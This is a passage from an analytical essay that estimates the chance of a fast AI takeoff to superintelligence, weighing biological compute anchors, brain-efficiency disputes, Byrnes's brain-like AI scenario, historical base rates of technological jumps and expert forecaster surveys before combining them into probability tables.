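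FLOP may also be the wrong unit. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Jacob Cannell, who has worked on neuroscience and graphics chips, points out that chips calculate hundreds of times faster than they can fetch data from memory, while the brain stores and processes information in the same place. He estimates that a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 memory operations during a 30-year upbringing, more than he thinks any AI training run had used by then. On that measure, some or all of the brain's apparent advantage over Grok 4 may come from its hardware, so better algorithms alone might not close the gap.

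### What the anchors imply about dates

Cotra raised the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP to 10^27, partly because human technologies have tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to produce as their natural counterparts. She then raised it to about 10^28, because companies could already afford smaller training runs and hadn't produced transformative AI.

Cotra gave more weight to anchors that combine a brain-sized model with the amount of data that neural networks usually need. Their results depend on the horizon, which is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better. Short horizons last from a second to 17 minutes, and long ones can take years. The genome anchor assumes a model with only as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes. Cotra doubts that researchers could design such a model without understanding how genes build a brain.

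All of these estimates assume the algorithms of 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. She expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Her biggest error was in algorithmic efficiency. Relying mainly on one paper about image recognition, she expected it to improve by 30% a year, but it improved by 200%.

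The table shows how much this error matters. It starts from about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in mid-2020 and gives the year when effective compute would reach each of Cotra's median estimates. The weights are the ones Epoch AI lists, and the remaining 10% covers the chance that all the anchors are too low.

| Anchor | Median, FLOP | Weight | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
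| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 15% | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10% | 2039 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 20% | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, every date falls before 2046. But the later dates are unreliable, because growth of 10.7-fold a year includes rapid growth in spending, and Cotra assumed that spending on a training run would not exceed 1% of the largest country's economic output. The earlier dates are more useful, because effective compute has already passed the median for the lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI. That counts against the anchor as a guide to current methods but doesn't refute it, since Cotra gave even odds that the true requirement was higher than the median.

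The four anchors that the faster rate reaches by the end of 2032 carry 60% of the weight. This fits reasonably well with the working value of 0.5 for *p*, the chance of expert-level AI research by then. But the 60% isn't an independent estimate of *p*, because each median comes from a very wide distribution, and transformative AI is a different milestone from expert-level AI research.

In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that her estimates of the required compute spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Effective compute would cross that whole range in 21 years if it grew 10.7-fold a year, or in 40 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year. Biological evidence can therefore support a high value of *a* even though it can't settle how much compute AI needs.

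### From chimpanzees to humans

A different argument from biology concerns *f*. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated several million years ago, a short time in evolution. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are about three times as large, but only humans have built cities and gone to the Moon. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change to a brain can produce an enormous increase in power. If AI research has a similar threshold, a modest improvement could take an AI from expert level to far beyond it.

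In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to build technology, so they are much worse at engineering than a brain of their size could be. When technology began to matter for human survival, evolution could improve the relevant abilities quickly because it hadn't selected for them before. AI developers, by contrast, constantly test their models on programming and research and train them to improve, so they are less likely to miss a large, easy gain.

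This reply is persuasive for the skills that developers measure, but weaker for research judgment, which is hard to test and which agents still lack. A training method that suddenly improved judgment could have a large effect, because agents already have the engineering skills to act on it.

Culture is probably a stronger objection to the comparison. Human brains reached roughly their present size hundreds of thousands of years ago, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and industry about 250. Most of the growth in human power therefore happened without a comparable change in the brain, as people learned from one another and added to what earlier generations knew. A person who grew up without that knowledge wouldn't build a rocket or even a plough.

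In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell argues that language made this possible by letting people compress their thoughts and pass them on, and he regards it as a transition that can happen only once. Large language models train on what people have written, so they already have much of the benefit. But AI systems could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do, because a developer can copy everything one model has learned into a million others. The human example doesn't show how large that advantage would be.

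Cannell also estimates that a human brain gets about ten times as much training as another primate's, because it is three times larger, childhood lasts three times longer, and its design has a few minor changes. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, slightly fewer than the 3.7 in the first year after full automation in Chan and colleagues' example. If every tenfold increase brought another leap like the one from ape to human, superintelligence could easily arrive within a year.

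Recent experience suggests that more compute doesn't reliably produce leaps like the one from chimpanzees to humans. Effective compute has grown more than tenfold a year since 2020, so if more compute reliably had this effect, AI should have made such a leap every year. Progress has been fast, but each generation of models has been recognisably an improved version of the last. The chimpanzee comparison is a reason to allow for an unexpected threshold. It doesn't show that one lies between expert-level research and superintelligence, so it justifies only a small increase in *f*.

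### Whether the brain is close to physical limits

Yudkowsky also argues that the brain leaves enormous room for improvement. He estimates that it uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy for its computations. Cannell disputes this in *Brain Efficiency*. He argues that if brains are already close to practical physical limits, AI will have used up most of the possible improvements by the time it matches them, so takeoff would have to be slower.

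Much of this dispute is about which physical limit applies. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, excluding the power it uses for other things. That is 10^-13 joules per operation, roughly 30 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit at body temperature. Cannell argues that a synapse does something closer to a multiplication than to erasing a single bit, and that a reliable multiplication takes far more energy. A brain a million times as efficient would use only about 30 times the one-bit minimum per operation, which he thinks is too little for any conventional computer.

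Several specialists doubt that the brain's energy use is anywhere near the theoretical minimum. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel calls such efficiency very unlikely. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert notes that a nerve cell uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its length, which he expects is far from the limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a post by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, argues that Cannell's analysis of energy use is flawed.

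In a response to *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, Cannell says his argument applies only to conventional computers. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less energy, but he doubts anyone will build practical ones soon. He is therefore claiming that engineers can't greatly improve on the brain's energy use without giving up something else, such as speed or small size. This could be true even if the brain uses far more energy than the theoretical minimum.

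The dispute matters less for a takeoff than either side suggests, because a machine can be larger than a brain. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, one reader imagines an artificial brain the size of a factory. Another points out that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but a jet is faster and carries hundreds of people. Energy costs wouldn't prevent superintelligence even if an artificial brain used 1,000 times as much power as a human one, or 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would cost $2 an hour to run, and a one-gigawatt power station could supply 50,000 of them.

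Cannell argues mainly against a takeoff that lasts days or weeks, not against the idea that AI can surpass humans. In 2023 he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. If training a human-level AI took 10^26 FLOP and the next level took ten times as much, training that next level would require all of those chips for ten days, and no developer could have acquired them all.

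This limit is now much looser. Growth of 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite, implies about 65 times as much AI computing power by October 2026. A company with 1% of that power could do the same training in about two weeks. The calculation is still evidence against a takeoff within days, but it does little to rule out one within a year, so it barely changes *f* as defined here.

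His argument about software matters more for *f*. Evolution produced nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years and reached similar solutions in several distantly related groups of animals. Researchers have since rediscovered the main one, learning with neural networks. Cannell infers that a radically more efficient approach probably doesn't exist, or is extremely hard to find. He adds that video game programmers usually reached the limits of each new generation of hardware within a few years.

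AI software has improved so quickly since 2020 that it seems unlikely to be near its limits. A threefold gain every year for five years makes training 243 times as efficient, and games on a fixed console have never improved by a comparable amount. But Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that part of the improvement depended on adding chips. If the stock of chips were fixed, Cannell's comparison with games may predict progress better than the recent trend does.

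## Judging whether a new method could cause a sudden jump

The discovery of a far better way to build AI could start a fast takeoff, even without language models that automate AI research. Systems built that way could overtake language models and reach superintelligence within months. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes the most detailed recent argument for this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects the better method to work like the brain.

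### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes first claims that intelligence has a fairly simple core, a general method of learning that works for almost any task. His evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He thinks the cortex starts out largely random and learns nearly everything it can do. A person can learn to control a new kind of robot in a few hours without a redesigned brain. Byrnes expects an AI with the same method to pick up new jobs in the same way.

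He also claims, mostly without argument, that language models lack this core and will never become superintelligent. He thinks they get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to the edge of what people already know and not much further. He says developers make up for the missing core with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes said he hadn't used coding agents but believed the reports of their rapid progress. If asked to predict what language models could do by then, he said, he would probably have guessed too low. He no longer says that they will "plateau", since they may keep improving at some things, as chess programs keep improving at chess. But he still thinks that some of their shortcomings are permanent, and that they struggle more the further a task is from their training data.

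This makes his claim harder to test, because progress in coding no longer counts much against it. He says language models can't, for example, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Open-ended research should provide an earlier test. The agents' failure in the shadow evaluations fits his claim, but it fits the trend in time horizons equally well. If agents begin to pass tests of open-ended research around 2028, his claim will look much weaker.

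Byrnes expects the new method to need very little computing. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level AI, with a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022. OpenAI used about 2×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, so a thousandth of that is about 2×10^22. This is a fiftieth of the central estimate for the computing a brain does in a lifetime, but within the range of estimates. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips. At roughly 10^15 FLOP a second each, they would finish training in about 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he suggests.

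His boldest claim is that once the method does anything that looks like general intelligence, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. Thirty person-years is two years of work for a team of 15. He says *AI 2027*, by contrast, assumes millions of person-years for the same stretch.

Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes little more. He argues that any obstacle serious enough to keep a brain-like system from superintelligence would also have kept it from doing useful intellectual work. Once the system could do such work, its developers could make it bigger and faster, run many copies, and search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for tricks they had missed.

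A weakness in the comparison with Go is that most intellectual work has no clear measure of success. Every game of Go ends with a clear winner, which gave AlphaZero a reliable signal of whether it had improved. People learn without such a signal, so a method exists, but this doesn't show that the method would pass human level as easily as AlphaZero did.

If all these claims are true, the new method could go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in zero to two years, perhaps in a single training run. AI that does AI research might shorten the last part of that period, but the scenario doesn't depend on it, so the returns to research effort, *r*, hardly matter. Byrnes thinks the method will probably arrive between 2030 and 2050.

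### Whether a weaker version would come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. So if many people are trying to build superintelligence, someone will build a slightly worse system first, and that system will already transform the world. By the same reasoning, a very valuable method probably won't go undiscovered for long while many well-funded people are looking for it.

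A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* applies this to brain-like AI. Before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone should be able to train a less efficient version in a large data centre. The commenter expects that version to automate big parts of AI research more than a year earlier. Developers could also combine an early version with language models, which would spread the gains over a longer period. Progress can also be slow even when a method's core is simple. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but researchers took many years to develop them this far.

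Byrnes doubts that combining the two would help. When people hear something they don't understand, they ask about it, and he thinks a habit of repeating it instead would get in the way of learning. He adds that an early version that can't do anything new gives no warning, because he counts his 0 to 30 person-years only from the point when the method does something language models can't.

The commenter also estimates from the record of Go programs that going from skilled human to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. Even 300 times Byrnes's 2×10^22 FLOP is only 6×10^24, less than a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The objection therefore works only if Byrnes also underestimates the computing the method needs. The increase would be a serious obstacle if, for example, human-level AI already needed a whole data centre.

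Another commenter points out that evolution improves brains through small changes, each of which must be useful by itself. The brain's method may therefore combine something like 20 separate innovations, and researchers might need years to find them all. A third commenter replies that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece. Both could be right, since researchers needn't discover the parts in the order evolution did.

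### Hanson and the need for small insights

The economist Robin Hanson made a related case for gradual progress in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps using its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

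Yudkowsky replied that the important factor is how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's tools helped engineers, but the engineers still had to do the thinking, whereas an AI that could do research would do the thinking itself.

Hanson also listed conditions that let one competitor get far ahead of the rest. One is that quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, which Byrnes believes is true of intelligence. The history of language models partly supports each side. Two changes account for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, so a few big ideas may matter more than Hanson thought. But much of the benefit appeared only as companies built larger models over several years. In a note added in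 July 2026, Byrnes argues that such slow gains come from language models' reliance on data and computing, and that a brain-like method wouldn't have this problem.

### The counterexamples

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make someone very rich. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and nuclear chain reactions. The suitcases and bats are weak evidence about AI, because hardly anyone was working on them, whereas companies are spending enormous sums on AI. He also points out that a $1 million prize hadn't produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, so strong incentives don't guarantee a quick answer, even when an elegant one may exist.

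Nuclear chain reactions are a better comparison because many capable physicists were working on the subject. In the exchange Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky notes that a nearly self-sustaining nuclear pile existed only about an hour before the first self-sustaining one, and that earlier piles produced little net power. Christiano's rule that a worse version comes first was true in this case but made no practical difference. The rule doesn't specify how much earlier the worse version appears, or whether it is good enough for anyone outside the project to notice.

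Yudkowsky's example from AI is AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which broke the trend with few new ideas. A commenter on the forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* attributes that jump to a sudden increase in resources. Language models already receive vast resources, so a similar jump in spending on them would be difficult. But if a neglected method started to look promising, companies could move thousands of existing chips to it within weeks.

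### How often technologies jump

Examples alone can't show how common such jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, measures each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Suppose a technology stands at 600 units and improves by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a 95-year jump. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it covers at least 100 years, and robust if it is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

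| Type of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 | Number of jumps |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 | 88 |
| At least 100 years | 15 | 39 |
| At least 10 years and robust | 16 | 20 |
| At least 100 years and robust | 12 | 14 |

The 14 jumps in the last row came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missiles. Of the trends studied, 32% had a large, robust jump, but that share is too high for technology in general because the researchers looked for cases that seemed abrupt. They started from about ninety suggestions of possible jumps (AI Impacts, 2019).

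Some of the jumps happened because a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't make the crossing until their range reached about 1,600 miles. A new kind of AI could likewise improve for years while still worse than language models at everything people cared about, then overtake them within months. People who followed the new method would have some warning, just as anyone who tracked the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump that missiles caused.

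The closest match to Byrnes's scenario is superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. For decades the record temperature rose by about 0.4 degrees a year, and physicists thought the leading theory ruled out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a new family of ceramic superconductors. The first worked at around 30 kelvin, close to the existing record, and the next year another worked above 90, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. A weaker version did come first, as Christiano would expect, but only about a year earlier.

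Grace also found that jumps are much more common in secondary features of products, such as the size of ships, than in measures closer to overall performance. The 16 trends for product features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years of progress, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. AI developers are mainly trying to improve general ability, which is a reason to expect smoother progress.

### The record within AI

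AI Impacts examined two trends in AI and found no jump in either that equaled ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Chess programs improved so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a jump of four years in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that made neural networks popular, was a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was based on only two years of data.

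The same method gives rough figures for two later advances in language models. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at the scale of 2017. If efficiency normally triples every year, that is about four years of progress. The four-year figure is probably an overestimate, because researchers had already improved LSTMs with some of the transformer's components.

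The other advance is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the full version of o1, an early reasoning model, in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 7 months, a trend that would have taken it from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 32 minutes for o1. o1 reached 40 minutes, about two months ahead of the trend. The larger change was that the time horizon doubled faster afterward. This fits a pattern in AI Impacts' data, where 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply also jumped at the same time as at least one of those changes.

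Neither advance comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but that threshold is a poor fit for AI, which improves so quickly that even a major jump can equal only a few years of progress. If the time horizon rose overnight from 12 hours to 10,000 hours, AI might go from a useful assistant to an expert researcher. At the old rate, that increase would take less than six years, so AI Impacts wouldn't count it.

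### Turning a base rate into a chance

AI Impacts found about 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year. If the risk is the same every year, the chance that a given trend has no such jump in the 20 years to the end of 2046 is 0.999^20, or about 98%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 2%.

Other ways of counting give very different answers. *a prior for technological discontinuities* looks at 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, which its editors didn't choose with jumps in mind, and counts 12 as having had a big jump. The average wait for the first jump was 1,055 years, which implies a chance of about 0.1% a year. Leaving out printing and counting from no earlier than 1750 cuts the wait to 88 years, or a chance of about 1% a year. For AI, the author guesses that there is a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust jump and, if it does have one, a 2% chance of it happening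 each year, but admits that this adjustment isn't principled.

AI Impacts' data also give a rate of jumps per new record instead of per year. About 1.4% of the new data points in its trends were large, robust jumps. The last two rows of the table assume that AI sets one or two significant records a year.

| Way of counting | Calculation | Chance by the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, per year | 1 − 0.999^20 | 2% |
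| Wikipedia technologies, clock starting no earlier than 1750 | 0.24 × (1 − 0.99^20) | 4% |
| Wikipedia technologies, adjusted for AI | 0.3 × (1 − 0.98^20) | 10% |
| AI Impacts, one record a year | 1 − 0.986^20 | 25% |
| AI Impacts, two records a year | 1 − 0.986^40 | 43% |

The 2% and the 43% come from the same data. The 2% is right if the chance of a jump depends on how much time passes, and the 43% is right if it depends on how often people make progress. We can't tell which is right from AI's history. Even if each yearly chess record had a 1.4% chance of being a large jump, there would be a 62% chance of seeing none from 1984 to 2018.

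None of these percentages is the chance of a fast takeoff, which would require a jump in general ability that continues all the way to superintelligence. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* points out that a jump in diagnosing cancer would be much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics. But the AI Impacts figures also leave out jumps of less than 100 years of progress, which could be more than enough for a fast takeoff. Base rates are therefore a reason to take Byrnes's scenario seriously, but they don't make it likely.

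A more direct estimate uses the earlier values for when AI reaches expert level at research. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.6, there is a 30% chance that this happens between 2033 and 2045. Suppose a new method is responsible in half of those cases, which makes 15%, and that a third of these new methods lead to superintelligence within a year. A third would be high compared with most of the history above, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that even Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, though he uses a different test for "fast". These assumptions give a 5% chance of a fast takeoff by this route. With the arrival probability, *a*, at 0.8, this adds about 6 percentage points to the speed probability, *f*.

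Someone who accepts all of Byrnes's premises would get a number far higher than 5%. If language models never reach expert level, and the new method is equally likely to arrive at any point in his range of 5 to 25 years, it has about a 77% chance of arriving by the end of 2045. Multiplying that by a 90% chance that the jump is sudden gives about 70%. Most of the difference comes from disagreement about whether language models will stall and how abruptly the new method would improve, and the history of other technologies can't settle either question.

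A new method makes the takeoff fast only if it is the first to reach expert level, or if it arrives soon after language models reach that level. If language models match human experts in 2031 and a new method produces superintelligence in 2039, the takeoff has lasted eight years, even if the final stage is sudden. Automated researchers could make it more likely that the new method is found quickly, although Byrnes doubts that language models will find it.

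## Combining the estimates into a probability

The models and the history leave a wide range of possible values for the speed probability, *f*, so choosing one takes judgment. Researchers and forecasters have given opinions about speed. Nobody has asked them about exactly the event that *f* describes, but their answers show which values would be unusual.

### What forecasters have said about speed

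METR (2025) asked the most precise question, in a pilot study run with the Forecasting Research Institute. 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

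The answers depend on both *a* and *f*, because AI might not be good enough at research by 2029. METR therefore also asked for forecasts assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. This last question is the closest anyone has come to asking about *f*. But two years at triple speed would bring only six years' worth of progress, which may not be enough for superintelligence.

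In October 2023, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked participants to assume that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of these participants, 282 estimated the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" after that point. Their median estimate was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Another 298 estimated the chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. Their median estimate was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

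A third group of 299 read a short argument that automated research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. About 53% of them gave it at least an "about even" chance of being broadly correct.

The 10% figure can't serve as *f* either, because the survey question differs from ours in three ways and nobody knows how the differences balance out. The two years start when machines can do every task, which may be long after they can do AI research, and a later start makes a short takeoff more likely. "All professions" includes physical work, which makes the endpoint harder to reach than superintelligence. But the question also counts machines that are vastly cheaper than people without being more capable, which makes the endpoint easier to reach.

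According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median answer to the two-year question was also 10% in 2016 and 2022. Over the same period, the researchers' expected date for human-level AI moved more than a decade closer. Perhaps they see takeoff speed and arrival date as separate questions, or perhaps few of them have thought much about speed.

Participants in the same survey estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half of each input. They thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. Automation mainly multiplies researcher effort, so these estimates are indirect evidence for a lower *f*. The evidence is weak, because many answers were exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some participants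 misunderstood the question.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth because of technical constraints. Eleven mentioned limited computing power. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

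Field and colleagues didn't collect probabilities of a fast takeoff, and they defined an intelligence explosion for participants as a self-sustaining process with exponential growth. AI progress is already roughly exponential, so a participant could expect an explosion in this sense and still think superintelligence would take twenty years.

These groups aren't representative of AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and found some of the 25 who took part by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. AI Impacts probably surveys too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds participants, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). People inside the companies have seen more of the recent progress, but they also have more reason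 to exaggerate it.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are much faster. *AI 2027* describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the project found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, which is too slow for the one-year limit but fast enough for the two-year limit. The project measures takeoff from automated coding, though, so the part after AI matches human experts at research could still take less than a year. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update whose title puts the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". But these dates describe a single expected course of events, so they don't give *f*, the probability that events go that way.

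The other direct estimate of speed is Davidson and Houlden's 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year. It also describes the pace of progress without specifying how capable AI would become.

### Mistakes in combining forecasts

Multiplying a published median for arrival by a published median for speed doesn't give a meaningful probability. For example, the Metaculus forecast implies an 89% chance of a general AI system by the end of 2045, and multiplying that by the experts' 20% gives 18%. But the Metaculus question requires a system that can assemble a model car, whereas METR's question is about effective compute. The 20% is also already low partly because AI research might not be automated by 2029, so the multiplication counts the risk of late arrival twice.

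Even when the definitions match, using medians can understate the probability. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report an older survey in which the median chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI was 10%, but the mean was 19%. Answers to AI Impacts' version of the question also varied widely, with the middle half running from 1% to 25% (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Someone who trusts every participant equally should use the mean, which could nearly double the result.

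People also count the same evidence twice. Davidson and Houlden's simulation already allows for returns to research effort, *r*, below 1, so lowering their 60% because *r* might be too low would count that doubt twice. The opposite mistake is to treat several early forecasts as independent confirmation of one another. They all extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizons, so a misleading trend would bias all of them.

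Finally, forecasting AGI is different from forecasting superintelligence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers. About 22% thought AGI already existed, but only 6% thought superintelligence did. The sample is small, but using the AGI answers as dates for superintelligence would badly misrepresent these researchers' views.

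### Three sets of inputs

The table gives sceptical, middle and short-timeline inputs for a calculation that assumes no pause. Where a cell has two values, the first is for the one-year limit and the second for the two-year limit.

| Input | Sceptical | Middle | Short-timeline | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches expert researchers by the end of 2032 (*p*) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Judgment |
| If not, it does so by the end of 2045 (*q*) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Judgment |
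| Arrival probability (*a*) | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.91 | Arithmetic |
| Share of arrivals after 2032 due to a new method | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Assumption |
| Returns to research are high enough for acceleration | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Tadepalli's 49% for the sceptic, otherwise judgment |
| If so, limited computing for experiments doesn't prevent it | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Equal weight on Whitfill and Wu's two versions for the middle, otherwise judgment |
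| If research accelerates, it produces superintelligence in time | 0.15 / 0.35 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.85 | Judgment |
| If research doesn't accelerate, it still does so in time | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.05 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.25 | Assumption |
| If a new method arrives first, it does so in time | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.33 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.7 | Assumption |

The arrival values are those worked out earlier. The sceptic's 0.58 is close to what AI Impacts' newest survey implies. Portfolio reports that the survey's 1,580 participants, who answered in December 2024, gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. At the other end, forecasters surveyed for AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.

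In the middle set, accelerating research has only a 30% chance of producing superintelligence within a year, because most of the acceleration in the worked examples came after the first year. AI could also remain weak in fields that lack quick feedback. A faster start or new chips could make up for some of this. The short-timeline value of 0.6 matches Davidson and Houlden's guess, on the assumption that three years of progress would be enough.

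Research that never accelerates could still produce a fast takeoff if automation gave it a large enough boost at the start. Such a boost seems unlikely because computing for experiments is scarce, so the values for this case are low.

In the middle set, the chance that research accelerates is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. The chance of a takeoff within a year, if language models reach expert level first, is therefore:

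0.35 × 0.3 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.14

The chance that a new method reaches expert level first is 0.15, as in the earlier estimate, which leaves 0.65 for language models. The chance of a fast takeoff by the end of 2046 is:

0.65 × 0.14 + 0.15 × 0.33 = 0.14

Dividing by the arrival probability of 0.80 gives an *f* of about 0.17. The same steps give the other results:

| Result | Sceptical | Middle | Short-timeline |
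|---|---|---|---|
| *f*, one-year limit | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Fast takeoff by the end of 2046, one-year limit | 3% | 14% | 42% |
| *f*, two-year limit | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Fast takeoff by the end of 2046, two-year limit | 6% | 25% | 62% |

The two-year results are about a percentage point too high, because a takeoff that lasts two years has to start by the end of 2044.

The sceptic's *f* of 0.11 for two years is close to the median of 10% in AI Impacts' survey. The middle value of *f* is about three times as high. Going above the surveys is reasonable because most central estimates of *r* are above 1, and because expert panels have recently underestimated the pace of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026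 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. But a panel can underestimate test scores and still be right about takeoff speed, so this error supports only a modest increase.

Past forecasts give little basis for choosing between the columns. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people with short and long timelines predicted that year's progress about equally well. Giving the middle set half the weight and the other two a quarter each produces 18% for the one-year limit and 30% for the two-year limit. Both figures are higher than the middle column's because the short-timeline estimates are much further from it than the sceptical ones.

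### Why the two routes aren't independent

The software loop contributes 9 percentage points to the middle estimate, and the new method contributes 5. We can add them because language models and a new method can't both be first to reach expert level. If automated researchers discover the new method during a takeoff, we count that case only under the software loop.

The 33% chance of a fast takeoff through a new method applies only to futures in which that method succeeds before language models do. Treating the routes as independent would wrongly apply it to every arrival, along with the 14% chance of a fast takeoff through the loop. The chance of at least one would then be 1 − (0.86 × 0.67), or about 42%, and multiplying by 0.80 would give 34%, more than twice the correct result.

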